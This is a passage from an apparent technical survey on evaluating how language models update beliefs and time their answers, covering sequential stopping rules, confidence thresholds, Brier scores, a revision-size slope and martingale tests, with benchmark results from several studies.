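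The turn at which a model first answers depends on the instructions and the scoring as well as on the model's belief. MINT, discussed later, records this turn, whereas GRACE's answering points were the steps at which a model's confidence first reached a threshold set from human play. In *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), models chose when to answer. Letters arrived one per turn, and the model could reply WAIT or say which of two target letters was more common. Answers were scored against all 20 letters, so an early answer was certain to be correct only once one target's lead exceeded the number of letters still to come.

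Seven open models (two Qwen 3.5, two Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 35B, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B) played ten such games in a row, without reasoning first, and received feedback after each game on whether they had been right. Over the games, their choices among the permitted replies became more concentrated, which Xue and colleagues treat as growing confidence. Their scores on the correct answer got worse, however, so the rising confidence was not a sign of learning in these games.

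Models may also time their answers by the length of the test. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that gather evidence with tools, built on models including Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents judged the evidence accurately but rarely stopped because of that judgement, and when they had a stated budget they tended to stop near its end. When the surrounding program stopped them based on their own judgements, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models, and doubling the budget did not change when they stopped. This is a reason to run the same evidence with two different announced lengths. If the turn at which a model first answers changes with the announced length, that turn is a poor measure of the model's belief.

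### Wald's test as a standard for stopping

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives the classic rule for how long to gather evidence before deciding between two hypotheses. His sequential probability ratio test adds up the weight of evidence for one hypothesis over the other and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes the symmetric version, with limits equally far from zero, which suits someone who initially favors neither hypothesis and considers both kinds of error equally bad.

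A threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With the 70/30 bags, a lead of two chips gives odds of only 5.4 to 1, while a lead of three gives 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.927. The rule is therefore to draw until one colour is three chips ahead and then name the matching bag, which gives the right answer about 92.7% of the time.

Wald's identity gives the average number of draws. Each draw increases the correct colour's lead by an average of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 chips. At the stopping point, the correct colour is ahead by 3 with probability 0.927 and behind by 3 with probability 0.073, so its average lead is 2.56. Dividing 2.56 by 0.4 gives about 6.4 draws.

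Someone who fixed the number of draws in advance and then went with the majority would need thirteen chips to do as well. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test. The sequential test saves draws by stopping early when the evidence is clear. About 37% of runs end after three draws, while about 6% need more than thirteen.

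The short runs are as reliable as the long ones. A lead of three justifies the same confidence of 0.927 whether it took three draws or fifteen. *CoupleFlow* (2026), which uses Wald's test to identify from brain signals which speaker a person is listening to, proves more generally that the threshold sets the accuracy, while the length only adapts to how fast the evidence arrives.

Testers can check a model's confidence without a reference belief at each step. If the confidence is sound, the model's answers when it first reaches 0.9 should be right at least 90% of the time, provided the questions weren't selected for being misleading. A model that reaches 0.9 after three steps and is right in only 70% of those cases is becoming confident too early, whatever its evidence was.

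The perfect reasoner is also a benchmark for stability. When it has just reached 0.927, there is about a one in three chance that the next chip will be contrary and lower its confidence to 0.84. A model whose confidence never falls after crossing the threshold responds too little to contrary evidence.

### Choosing the threshold

When a model can only answer or abstain, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold according to the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1+λ). Under this rule, a threshold of 0.9 is right only when the penalty is nine points, and quiz bowl's half-point penalty gives the threshold of one third worked out earlier. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule to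 agents that turn clinical questions into database queries, but only after an agent's final step, when it can no longer wait for more evidence.

Before the final step, the model can also gather more evidence. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) analyses the choice between acting now and taking another observation when each observation adds to the loss. For the chips, the table gives each rule's total loss, measured in draws, if a wrong answer is as bad as 50 extra draws or 25.

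| Threshold | Lead needed | Average draws | Right answers | Total cost, error = 50 draws | Total cost, error = 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.0 | 70.0% | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 3.4 | 84.5% | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 6.4 | 92.7% | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% | 11.0 | 10.2 |

A threshold of 0.90 gives the lowest total penalty when one error counts as much as 50 draws. If the penalty per draw doubles, so that an error counts as much as only 25 draws, 0.80 is better. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* reports the same pattern in simulation: doubling the penalty per observation led to earlier and less accurate decisions. It also shows that the best rule for such a problem is a Wald test, with limits determined by the penalties for errors and observations.

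A rule that looks only one draw ahead can stop too early. With a lead of one chip, the chance of error is 0.30. After one more draw it is still 0.30 on average, because a contrary chip would only bring the colours level. The rule therefore stops at a confidence of 0.70. If an error counts as much as 50 draws, stopping there has an expected loss of 15 draws, compared with about 9 for continuing to a lead of three, including the extra draws.

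The best threshold also changes when the evidence is about to run out. With a lead of two and one chip left, the last draw can't change the answer, so drawing it is pointless, but the same lead would justify continuing if many chips remained. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a paper on AI agents, handles a fixed last step by working backwards from it, comparing the loss from acting with the expected loss from continuing at each step. Wald's constant threshold is a good standard for a long test, but it requires slightly too much evidence near the end of a short one.

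In most tests, errors and delay have no real consequences, so any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It can also exaggerate or hide a model's errors, as the five-step example shows.

| Threshold | Reference, first step | Reference, stable step | Model, first step | Model, stable step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

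With a threshold of 0.95, the model's timing looks perfect. At 0.90 it first becomes confident two steps early, and at 0.80 it first becomes confident on time but its confidence becomes stable two steps early. These errors come from modest overconfidence in the first three steps. At step 2, for example, the model gave 0.92 where the evidence justified 0.857, a difference of less than three decibans. Reporting results at several thresholds, chosen in advance, shows whether a finding depends on the choice of threshold. It also helps to report the reference belief at the step where the model crosses the threshold, because reaching 0.9 when the evidence justifies 0.86 is a much smaller error than reaching it when the evidence justifies 0.5.

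### Runs that never reach the threshold

A run in which the model never reaches 0.9 has no step of first confidence, and leaving it out of the average can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two models each answer ten questions, with eight steps per question. Model C reaches 0.9 at step 2 on four questions and never reaches it on the other six. Model D reaches it at step 2 on the same four questions and at step 6 on the rest. If only the runs that reached 0.9 are counted, the average is 2 for Model C and 4.4 for Model D, so Model C looks faster, although Model D was at least as fast on every question.

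The simplest remedy is to report the share of runs that had reached the threshold by each step. For Model C this is 40% from step 2 onwards, and for Model D it is 40% at step 2 and 100% at step 6. If a single number is necessary, the tester can report the median, counting runs that didn't reach the threshold as later than the last step. The median is 6 for Model D and "not reached" for Model C. The tester can also count those unfinished runs as lasting the whole test, which gives averages of 5.6 for Model C and 4.4 for Model D. These averages put the models in the right order, but Model C's is a minimum because nobody knows when it would have become confident in its unfinished runs.

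A model may also be correct never to reach the threshold. In a test of twelve chips, a perfect reasoner fails to reach 0.9 for either bag in about one sequence in ten. A tester with a reference belief should therefore check whether the evidence in each run ever justified 0.9. If it did and the model stayed below 0.9, that suggests underreaction. If the evidence never justified 0.9 but the model reached it at any step, its confidence was premature.

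In runs where both the model and the reference become confident, the tester can subtract the reference's step from the model's, so minus two means the model was two steps early. Averaging these differences can mislead, because a run that is two steps early and another that is two steps late average to zero. It is better to report the shares of runs that are early, on time and late.

### Earliness and accuracy together

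The number of steps a model takes to become confident means little without the accuracy of its answers at that point. A model that always claimed certainty after one chip would have the best possible score for earliness but would be right only 70% of the time.

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports unusually complete figures of this kind, but for a Bayesian program for tongue assessment in traditional Chinese medicine rather than a language model. Image and pulse classifiers set the starting probabilities of 33 syndromes, and the program then picks questions from a bank of 32 and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The 2,599 test cases combined real tongue photographs with assigned syndromes, computer-generated pulses and simulated answers. In a separate trial of twelve cases, a small language model, Qwen 3 4B, only phrased questions and interpreted replies. The figures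 therefore illustrate the statistics but don't measure how language models revise beliefs or how well the method would diagnose patients.

In the table, "cost" is the total cost of the questions asked, which is 33.2 if all 32 are asked. The results are for photographs that were not dimmed or blurred.

| Threshold | Cases that ever reached it | Right at first crossing | Cases above it at the end | Right at the end | Cost, cases that reached it | Cost, all cases |
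|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.2% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 2.09 | 4.84 |
| 60% | 78.4% | 69.1% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 2.76 | 9.35 |
| 70% | 61.4% | 76.8% | 46.8% | 85.0% | 3.29 | 14.83 |
| 80% | 44.9% | 84.4% | 34.3% | 89.8% | 3.73 | 19.95 |
| 90% | 27.6% | 92.0% | 21.0% | 94.9% | 4.43 | 25.27 |
| 95% | 16.5% | 95.8% | 12.4% | 97.3% | 5.27 | 28.60 |

The two cost columns show that raising the threshold from 50% to 95% adds about 3 to the cost for cases that reached the threshold, but nearly 24 over all cases. The increase is larger over all cases because most of them use up every question without reaching 95%.

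For thresholds of 60% and above, about a quarter of the cases that reached the threshold had fallen back below it by the end. These reversals don't indicate a fault in the program, because accuracy at the first crossing was higher than the threshold in every case, as it should be if the probabilities are sound. Accuracy was higher still at the end because a case that has just crossed 80%, for example, is usually only a little above it, while many cases are far above it after all the questions.

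Which stopping point is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With an 80% threshold, answering as soon as confidence first crosses it gives a right answer in 37.9% of all cases and a wrong one in 7.0%. Waiting until the end and answering only if confidence is then above 80% gives a right answer in 30.8% and a wrong one in 3.5%. Stopping early therefore doubles the errors, but it also adds about seven right answers per hundred cases and requires much less questioning. Leaving aside the saved questions, stopping early is better if a wrong answer does less than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

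Whether confidence stays stable can be known only afterwards, so a system in use needs a substitute criterion. For issuing reports, Liu and Wang set stricter thresholds for each syndrome and tried requiring the same syndrome to stay above its threshold after one more answer. The extra requirement lowered the share of cases that received a report from 9.1% to 8.4% and raised accuracy among them only from 97.7% to 97.9%, because the strict thresholds already left few errors to catch.

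### Questioning an unreliable witness

In the tests described so far, the tester chose what evidence the model received. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model collects its own. The paper's benchmark, VisualNoiseQA, has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images that the model isn't shown. The model sends questions to a second model, the "sensor", which is shown the image but often answers incorrectly. The program puts each question to the sensor five times, picks one reply at random, and gives it to the reasoning model along with the number of the five replies that agreed with it. The reasoning model then sends another question or gives its answer.

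Nguyen and colleagues used two sensors, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They kept only questions that the sensor answered correctly in one to five of eleven attempts, and that a person working under the same blind conditions had solved. They tried three prompts on eight reasoning models. In one of these, belief-state prompting, they told the model to start with equal probabilities, update them after each reply, and answer once it was at least 90% confident. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under this prompt, with the InternVL sensor first and the Qwen sensor second.

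| Reasoner | Perception | Charts | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.0 / 70.0 | 86.0 / 92.0 | 69.3 / 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 48.6 / 50.8 | 59.8 / 60.6 | 61.0 / 67.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.0 / 42.0 | 32.0 / 29.0 | 60.7 / 61.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 43.0 / 49.6 | 36.2 / 35.2 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.6 / 49.4 | 43.4 / 45.0 | 42.7 / 48.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 39.8 / 43.8 | 38.2 / 40.8 | 43.2 / 45.0 |
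| Qwen 3 8B | 38.8 / 38.4 | 28.6 / 30.8 | 32.1 / 38.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.0 / 42.8 | 34.8 / 29.2 | 32.9 / 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8 / 36.8 | 42.2 / 40.8 | 32.7 / 37.3 |
| Sensor alone | 27.0 / 20.3 | 35.7 / 33.7 | 25.2 / 25.3 |

Part of the gap arises because only questions that a person had solved were kept, which favours people even though different people took the final test. The chart questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%, but most models scored lower. By design, the sensor is wrong more often than right on these questions, so a reasoner that sensibly trusted a fairly reliable sensor would be misled.

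To measure when models became confident, Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 finished conversations by Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 2.5 7B on SeedBench (the perception questions) and CVQA (one of three sets of knowledge questions). They replayed each conversation up to a given step and asked the same model what probabilities its reasoning had implied at that point. After one step, the smaller model was more than 0.7 confident in some option in 46% of its SeedBench conversations, compared with 13% for the larger model. The next table gives the average step at which confidence reached 0.7 and the share of conversations in which it ever did, grouped by whether the final answer was right.

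| Questions and model | Step, right answers | Step, wrong answers | Reached 0.7, right answers | Reached 0.7, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeedBench, Qwen 3.5 122B | 3.1 | 3.0 | 90% | 94% |
| SeedBench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.8 | 1.9 | 94% | 98% |
| CVQA, Qwen 3.5 122B | 3.6 | 4.1 | 92% | 88% |
| CVQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1 | 2.6 | 97% | 92% |

The smaller model became confident about 1.6 times as fast, and it gained less from the evidence. Its average probability for the true answer rose only from 0.25 to about 0.32, while the larger model's reached 0.44 on SeedBench and 0.57 on CVQA. The smaller model finished with more confidence in its wrong answers (0.93) than in its right ones (0.89). Both figures are close to the 90% required in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the model was matching its stated confidence to that instruction.

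The larger model became confident later than the smaller one, but its confidence was hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On SeedBench, its wrong runs reached 0.7 confidence at the same point as its right runs, and did so slightly more often. If these runs were about as accurate as those in the main results, around half of the larger model's runs that reached 0.7 ended in a wrong answer, compared with about six in ten of the smaller model's.

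One case shows how extra steps can fail to help. The question was whether a woman's boots overlapped her jeans, her jeans overlapped her boots, or neither. A human participant received a reply from the sensor that the jeans were over the boots, then one that the boots were over the jeans, both with high agreement. The participant then asked what was near each item instead of asking about overlap, and correctly concluded that they were side by side. Both models also received contradictory replies and noticed the conflict. The smaller model chose the reply with more agreement, which was wrong. The larger model asked further questions and settled on the opposite answer, which was also wrong.

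Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, within this comparison, faithful tracking of beliefs depends on how capable the model is. Two models can't establish this, because they differ in size, generation and training, and any of these could be responsible. Adding Qwen 2.5 72B, which was already in the benchmark, would have helped to separate size from generation.

The models also saw different evidence. The smaller model opened with a question about a particular detail in 57% of conversations. The larger model did so in only 25%, and more often asked for a general description. A direct reply about the disputed detail justifies a bigger change in belief than a description of the scene, so some of the difference between 46% and 13% may reflect what each model asked. Showing both models the same recorded replies would remove this difference in evidence.

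Asking for the model's beliefs afterwards makes the measurement less certain. The replayed text included the model's comments on the latest reply, so the model was partly interpreting its own prose and might have converted "this suggests B" to a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. The researchers also set the starting beliefs to equal probabilities instead of measuring them, so any earlier leaning would look like a reaction to the first reply. A tester can avoid both problems by copying the conversation at each step, including before any evidence arrives, asking for probabilities in the copy, and continuing the original without the question.

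## Scoring the size and direction of each revision

The step at which a model becomes confident depends on all its earlier revisions, and errors in those revisions can cancel out. To judge a single revision, the tester has to compare the change a piece of evidence caused with the change it justified.

Suppose a model's belief in an answer is 0.20. It then receives evidence three times as probable if the answer is true as if it is false, and raises its belief to 0.60. The table shows this revision on three scales.

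| Scale | Before | Justified belief after | Model's belief after | Justified change | Model's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| Natural log-odds | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Decibans | −6.0 | −1.2 | +1.8 | +4.8 | +7.8 |

The evidence carried 4.8 decibans and the model moved 7.8, so it overreacted by a factor of about 1.6.

Suppose the model had wrongly been at 0.35 before this evidence and moved to 0.43. Its final belief is exactly right, but only because it underreacted and this cancelled an earlier mistake. It moved 1.4 decibans when the evidence justified 4.8. To catch this, the tester has to measure each revision from the model's own previous belief, not from the reference belief.

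Good calibration can also hide revisions of the wrong size. A model that remembers only the latest chip from the 70/30 bags would answer 0.70 after any red chip and 0.30 after any blue one. It would be perfectly calibrated, because the mostly red bag is the source in 70% of the cases where the latest chip is red. Each red chip should raise the model's answer by 3.7 decibans, but this model moves 7.4 decibans, from 0.30 to 0.70, when a red chip follows a blue one, and doesn't move at all when a red chip follows another red one.

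Decibans need some care when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 is a change of 3 decibans, nearly as much as the evidence from a red chip, and a model that rounds to whole percentages can't make a smaller revision from 0.01. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so the tester has to replace them with something like 0.001 and 0.999.

### Biological hypotheses with hidden results

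The justified revision is usually impossible to calculate outside artificial problems. But a tester with thousands of questions can use the outcomes to check whether revisions were the right size on average. Igoe and colleagues did this with EDB-Bio, a benchmark with 96,000 training episodes built from published data in three areas of biology. For each episode, they started with a real measurement, stated the hypothesis it tests, and hid the result. The model must give the probability that the result supports the hypothesis.

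| Source of data | Hypothesis | The result supports it if |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe, on drug responses | A drug raises (or lowers) a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells | The change is statistically significant, larger than a factor of 1.4, and in the stated direction |
| DepMap, on gene knockouts | A line of cancer cells depends on a gene to grow | Disabling the gene does at least half the harm of disabling a typical essential gene, and the estimated probability of dependency is at least 0.5 |
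| GWAS Catalog, on genetic associations | A genetic variant raises (or lowers) a trait | The p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the direction matches |

Half of the hypotheses in each area are supported. Most of the others had inconclusive results, so they are not necessarily false. About two thirds of the unsupported Tahoe hypotheses were inconclusive, and the rest had a significant result in the opposite direction. In the other two areas, about 85% of the unsupported hypotheses were inconclusive.

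The evidence consists of up to 16 other results, in random order. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance, from results closely related to the hidden measurement, such as the same drug in another cell line, to unrelated controls. One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. Two of its seven pieces of evidence showed the drug raising the gene's activity in other cell lines, and the other five showed no significant effect. A model trained on the benchmark answered 0.20. In the hidden measurement, the drug had raised the gene's activity, so the hypothesis was unsupported.

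Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, and Qwen 3 30B with and without it. They also trained three versions of the Qwen model, called Ibis0, on the benchmark. One reasons before writing a probability, another writes the probability immediately, and the third, the classifier, outputs a number without writing any text.

### The Brier score and what training changed

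The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the same average squared error as in the GRACE results. If a hypothesis has a probability *p* of being supported and the model reports *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is *q* = *p*. At a true probability of 0.7, for example, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 0.9 has a worse one, 0.25. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best expected score. Such a rule is suitable for training as well as testing, because the model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. The two versions of Ibis0 that write a probability were trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The classifier was trained with a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper.

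The table gives averages over the three areas for 6,000 test episodes. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen supported hypothesis gets a higher number than an unsupported one. For the last column, Igoe and colleagues rescaled and shifted each model's log-odds to fit the known outcomes in half of the episodes, then applied that correction to the other half.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score after correction |
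|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Qwen 3 30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 | 0.232 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.70 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.73 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 | 0.171 |

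GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well but scored worse than a program that always answers 0.5. The correction removes most of this gap, so the main problem was the scale of their probabilities, which were too low on average.

The benchmark may have caused much of that problem. In the original data, only about 9% of Tahoe measurements are significant and about 10% of DepMap pairs are dependencies. A low starting probability would be sensible at those rates, but Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half of them would be supported. The GWAS Catalog, by contrast, consists mostly of positive findings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 on it, compared with 0.338 on Tahoe and 0.292 on DepMap. Telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

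Training may have worked partly by teaching the models that 50% of the hypotheses are supported. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58 to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. All three areas share the 50% rate, so what the classifier learned about that rate would carry over even if nothing else did. The hidden result for 53% of the GWAS test hypotheses appears in the training evidence, but removing every overlapping episode changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

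### Beta, a measure of revision size

For 768 of the test episodes, the models gave a probability at every stage from no evidence to 16 pieces. Igoe and colleagues scored these revisions with a slope, β, which they calculated as follows:

1. Convert each revision to decibans, leaving out any that are exactly zero.
2. Sort the revisions into five bands by starting belief and five tiers by size.
3. For each tier, find the odds that the hypothesis turned out to be supported. Divide them by the corresponding odds for near-zero revisions from the same band of starting beliefs, combine the bands, and convert the result to decibans. Call it ψ.
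4. Fit a line through the origin, where *x* is the average revision in a tier relative to the near-zero tier: β = Σxψ / Σx².

Suppose a model often starts with a probability near 0.40. After near-zero revisions, 40% of the hypotheses turn out to be supported, and after revisions of +10 decibans, 55% do. The odds are 0.67 and 1.22, a ratio of 1.83, or 2.6 decibans. The model moved 10 decibans for evidence worth 2.6, so β is 0.26. A β of 1 means that revisions are the right size on average, a lower β means overreaction, and a higher β means underreaction.

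Every model had a β below 1. Qwen 3 30B without reasoning had the lowest, at 0.13, meaning its revisions were about eight times too large. Ibis0 without reasoning had the highest, at 0.89, and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell in between. The classifier had the best Brier score and the best ranking but a β of only 0.41, which makes it a real example of a model that gives good answers but revises them by the wrong amount.

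The β of 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning excludes the 68% of pieces of evidence after which the model left its probability unchanged. If some of that evidence justified a small revision, the model underreacted to it, but this didn't affect its score.

On average, every model raised its belief after supporting evidence, lowered it after refuting evidence, and changed it little after inconclusive evidence. The models were less good at reserving large revisions for the most relevant evidence. The correlation between the size of a revision and the biologists' ranking was 0.18 to 0.37 for Ibis0 without reasoning, depending on the area, and 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier. On Tahoe, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect relative to measurements of the gene in question, although the biologists' ranking could also be wrong.

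Another check is whether the model's revisions add up, which can be tested without outcomes or a ranking. Igoe and colleagues took a supporting result from Tahoe or DepMap, made a refuting copy by reversing the direction of its effect, and showed the model each one separately and then both together. The revision from the pair should equal the sum of the two separate revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this sum by 0.3 decibans, the two versions of Ibis0 that write probabilities by about 1, Claude Opus 5 by 1.6, the classifier by 4.2, and Qwen 3 30B without reasoning by 7.5. A model that overreacts consistently can still pass this check.

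Correctly sized revisions should also help in choosing which experiment to run next. A program that used Ibis0 to predict how much each of 16 experiments would reduce its uncertainty gained 0.155 bits of information from its first choice. Models asked to choose directly gained at most 0.062 bits, and random choice gained 0.023. But the classifier both guided the program's choices and measured the information gained, so the comparison favours experiments that change the classifier's predictions, whether or not the change is justified. The program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on a fairer measure, the probability given to the true answer.

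### Probabilities that are too low and revisions that are too large

Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident, meaning that the models gave hypotheses too low a probability of being supported. A model can be underconfident in this sense and still overreact, because overreaction concerns how far the probability moves, not its level.

Suppose half of all hypotheses are supported, and two pieces of evidence each justify a rise of 2 decibans. The justified belief goes from 0.50 to 0.72. A model that starts at 0.10 and moves 5 decibans each time ends at 0.53. Its final belief is too low, even though both revisions were two and a half times the justified size. β can detect the oversized revisions despite the low start because it compares revisions from similar starting beliefs.

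Large revisions can also produce little net movement, because excessive moves in opposite directions cancel. After all 16 pieces of evidence, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans towards the correct answer. Qwen 3 30B without reasoning moved furthest, at 4.4 decibans, but had the worst Brier score.

### Whether noise alone could lower beta

Models that write a probability may give a different one each time they are asked. Igoe and colleagues used a single reply at each stage of this test, so some of the measured revisions were random variation. This variation makes revisions larger without making them better at predicting the outcome, which lowers β.

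How far it falls depends on how the random variation compares with the justified revisions. Suppose a perfect reasoner always starts from the same belief, its justified revisions have a standard deviation of 2 decibans, and random error in its replies has the same standard deviation. Then

β ≈ variance of justified revisions ÷ (variance of justified revisions + variance of error) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5

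Noise alone could therefore make a perfect reasoner appear to overreact by a factor of two. To bring β down to 0.13, the error would need a standard deviation about 2.6 times that of the justified revisions.

The classifier gives the same number every time it sees the same text, yet its β was only 0.41, so random variation in replies can't explain all the overreaction on this benchmark. For the other models, the true β is probably higher than the reported one, by an unknown amount. Testers can reduce this error by asking each question several times and averaging the replies. Alternatively, they can collect two independent replies, use the first to sort the revisions into tiers, and use the second to measure their size.

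### The martingale test

A different test requires neither a reference belief nor an outcome. A rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have a reason to be more confident today. In symbols, where *b* is the current belief and Δ*b* the next change in it,

E(Δb | b) = 0

A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

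In the chip example, the belief in the mostly red bag is 0.70 after one red chip. The next chip is red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, and would raise the belief to 0.845. It is blue with probability 0.42 and would lower the belief to 0.50. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.50, or 0.70. The reasoner therefore knows that the next chip will change its belief, but the expected change is zero.

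The model that remembers only the latest chip fails this test. When it is at 0.70, its next answer will be 0.70 or 0.30, with an average of 0.53, so a fall is predictable on average. β would not detect this fault because, from a given starting belief, the model's answers after a red chip and a blue chip differ by the correct amount, 7.4 decibans, but the midpoint between them is wrong. If the zero revisions were kept in the calculation, the model's β would be exactly 1.

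He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure by fitting a line to many revisions:

Δb = M × b + constant + error

The score is the slope *M*. If beliefs that start at 0.80 rise by an average of 0.04 and beliefs that start at 0.20 fall by an average of 0.04, *M* is 0.08/0.60, or 0.13. A positive slope means beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens after overreaction.

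The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. GPT-4o also served as the judge, estimating the belief expressed in each step of a model's reasoning. When the models reasoned alone, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper acceptance and 0.10 for opinions. At 0.10, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.80 and one that starts at 0.20 widens by six percentage points with each step of reasoning.

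Instructions to think critically had little effect on the average score. All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the model was instructed to stick to its first view. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Setups with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores on forecasts, but there was no such relationship on papers.

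A positive *M* shows that revisions were predictable, but not which belief was wrong. A model that first says 0.60 when its information justifies 0.80, then corrects itself, started too low but revised well. The judge could create the same pattern by scoring a cautious opening sentence as 0.60 and a firm conclusion as 0.80 when the model's view had not changed. A score of zero doesn't prove that revisions are sound, either. A model that never revises scores zero, and so does one that adds five points to every belief, because the constant absorbs the shift. He and colleagues also tested models on their own reasoning, mostly without new outside evidence, so their results are weak evidence of how models respond to a new fact.

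### Choosing experiments in chemistry and biology

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the martingale test to models that did receive new data. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 397B and GLM-4.7 chose experiments over ten rounds and saw the real results after each round. Their goals included finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction or the best version of a protein. Some prompts gave the chemical names, others gave only chemical properties, and others disguised the task as choices among cars, animals and trees.

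A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the models' choices. The two sets of beliefs correlated at 0.76.

Besides the martingale slope, they used a measure of excess movement, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in all the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational reasoner, the two have the same expected value:

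expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

For the second chip, starting from 0.70, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.058 under correct updating. The model that uses only the latest chip has an expected movement of 0.134 but no fall in uncertainty, because it only moves between 0.70 and 0.30, which are equally uncertain. Positive excess movement indicates overreaction, and negative excess movement indicates entrenchment.

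Noise distorts both measures. If a judge happens to read a belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, so even a perfect reasoner appears to reverse itself. If σ² is the variance of the reading error and *V* the variance of the true beliefs, a perfect reasoner's expected slope is not zero but

M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

Its excess movement also rises by twice the total variance of the error at each step.

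To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues used the belief from one step earlier, whose error is independent of the errors in the current revision:

corrected M = Cov(Δb, earlier b) / Cov(current b, earlier b)

For excess movement, they estimated the noise from how often consecutive moves reversed each other, then subtracted it. They checked the corrections on 300 simulated runs by a perfect reasoner with noisy readings. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001, both close to the correct value of zero.

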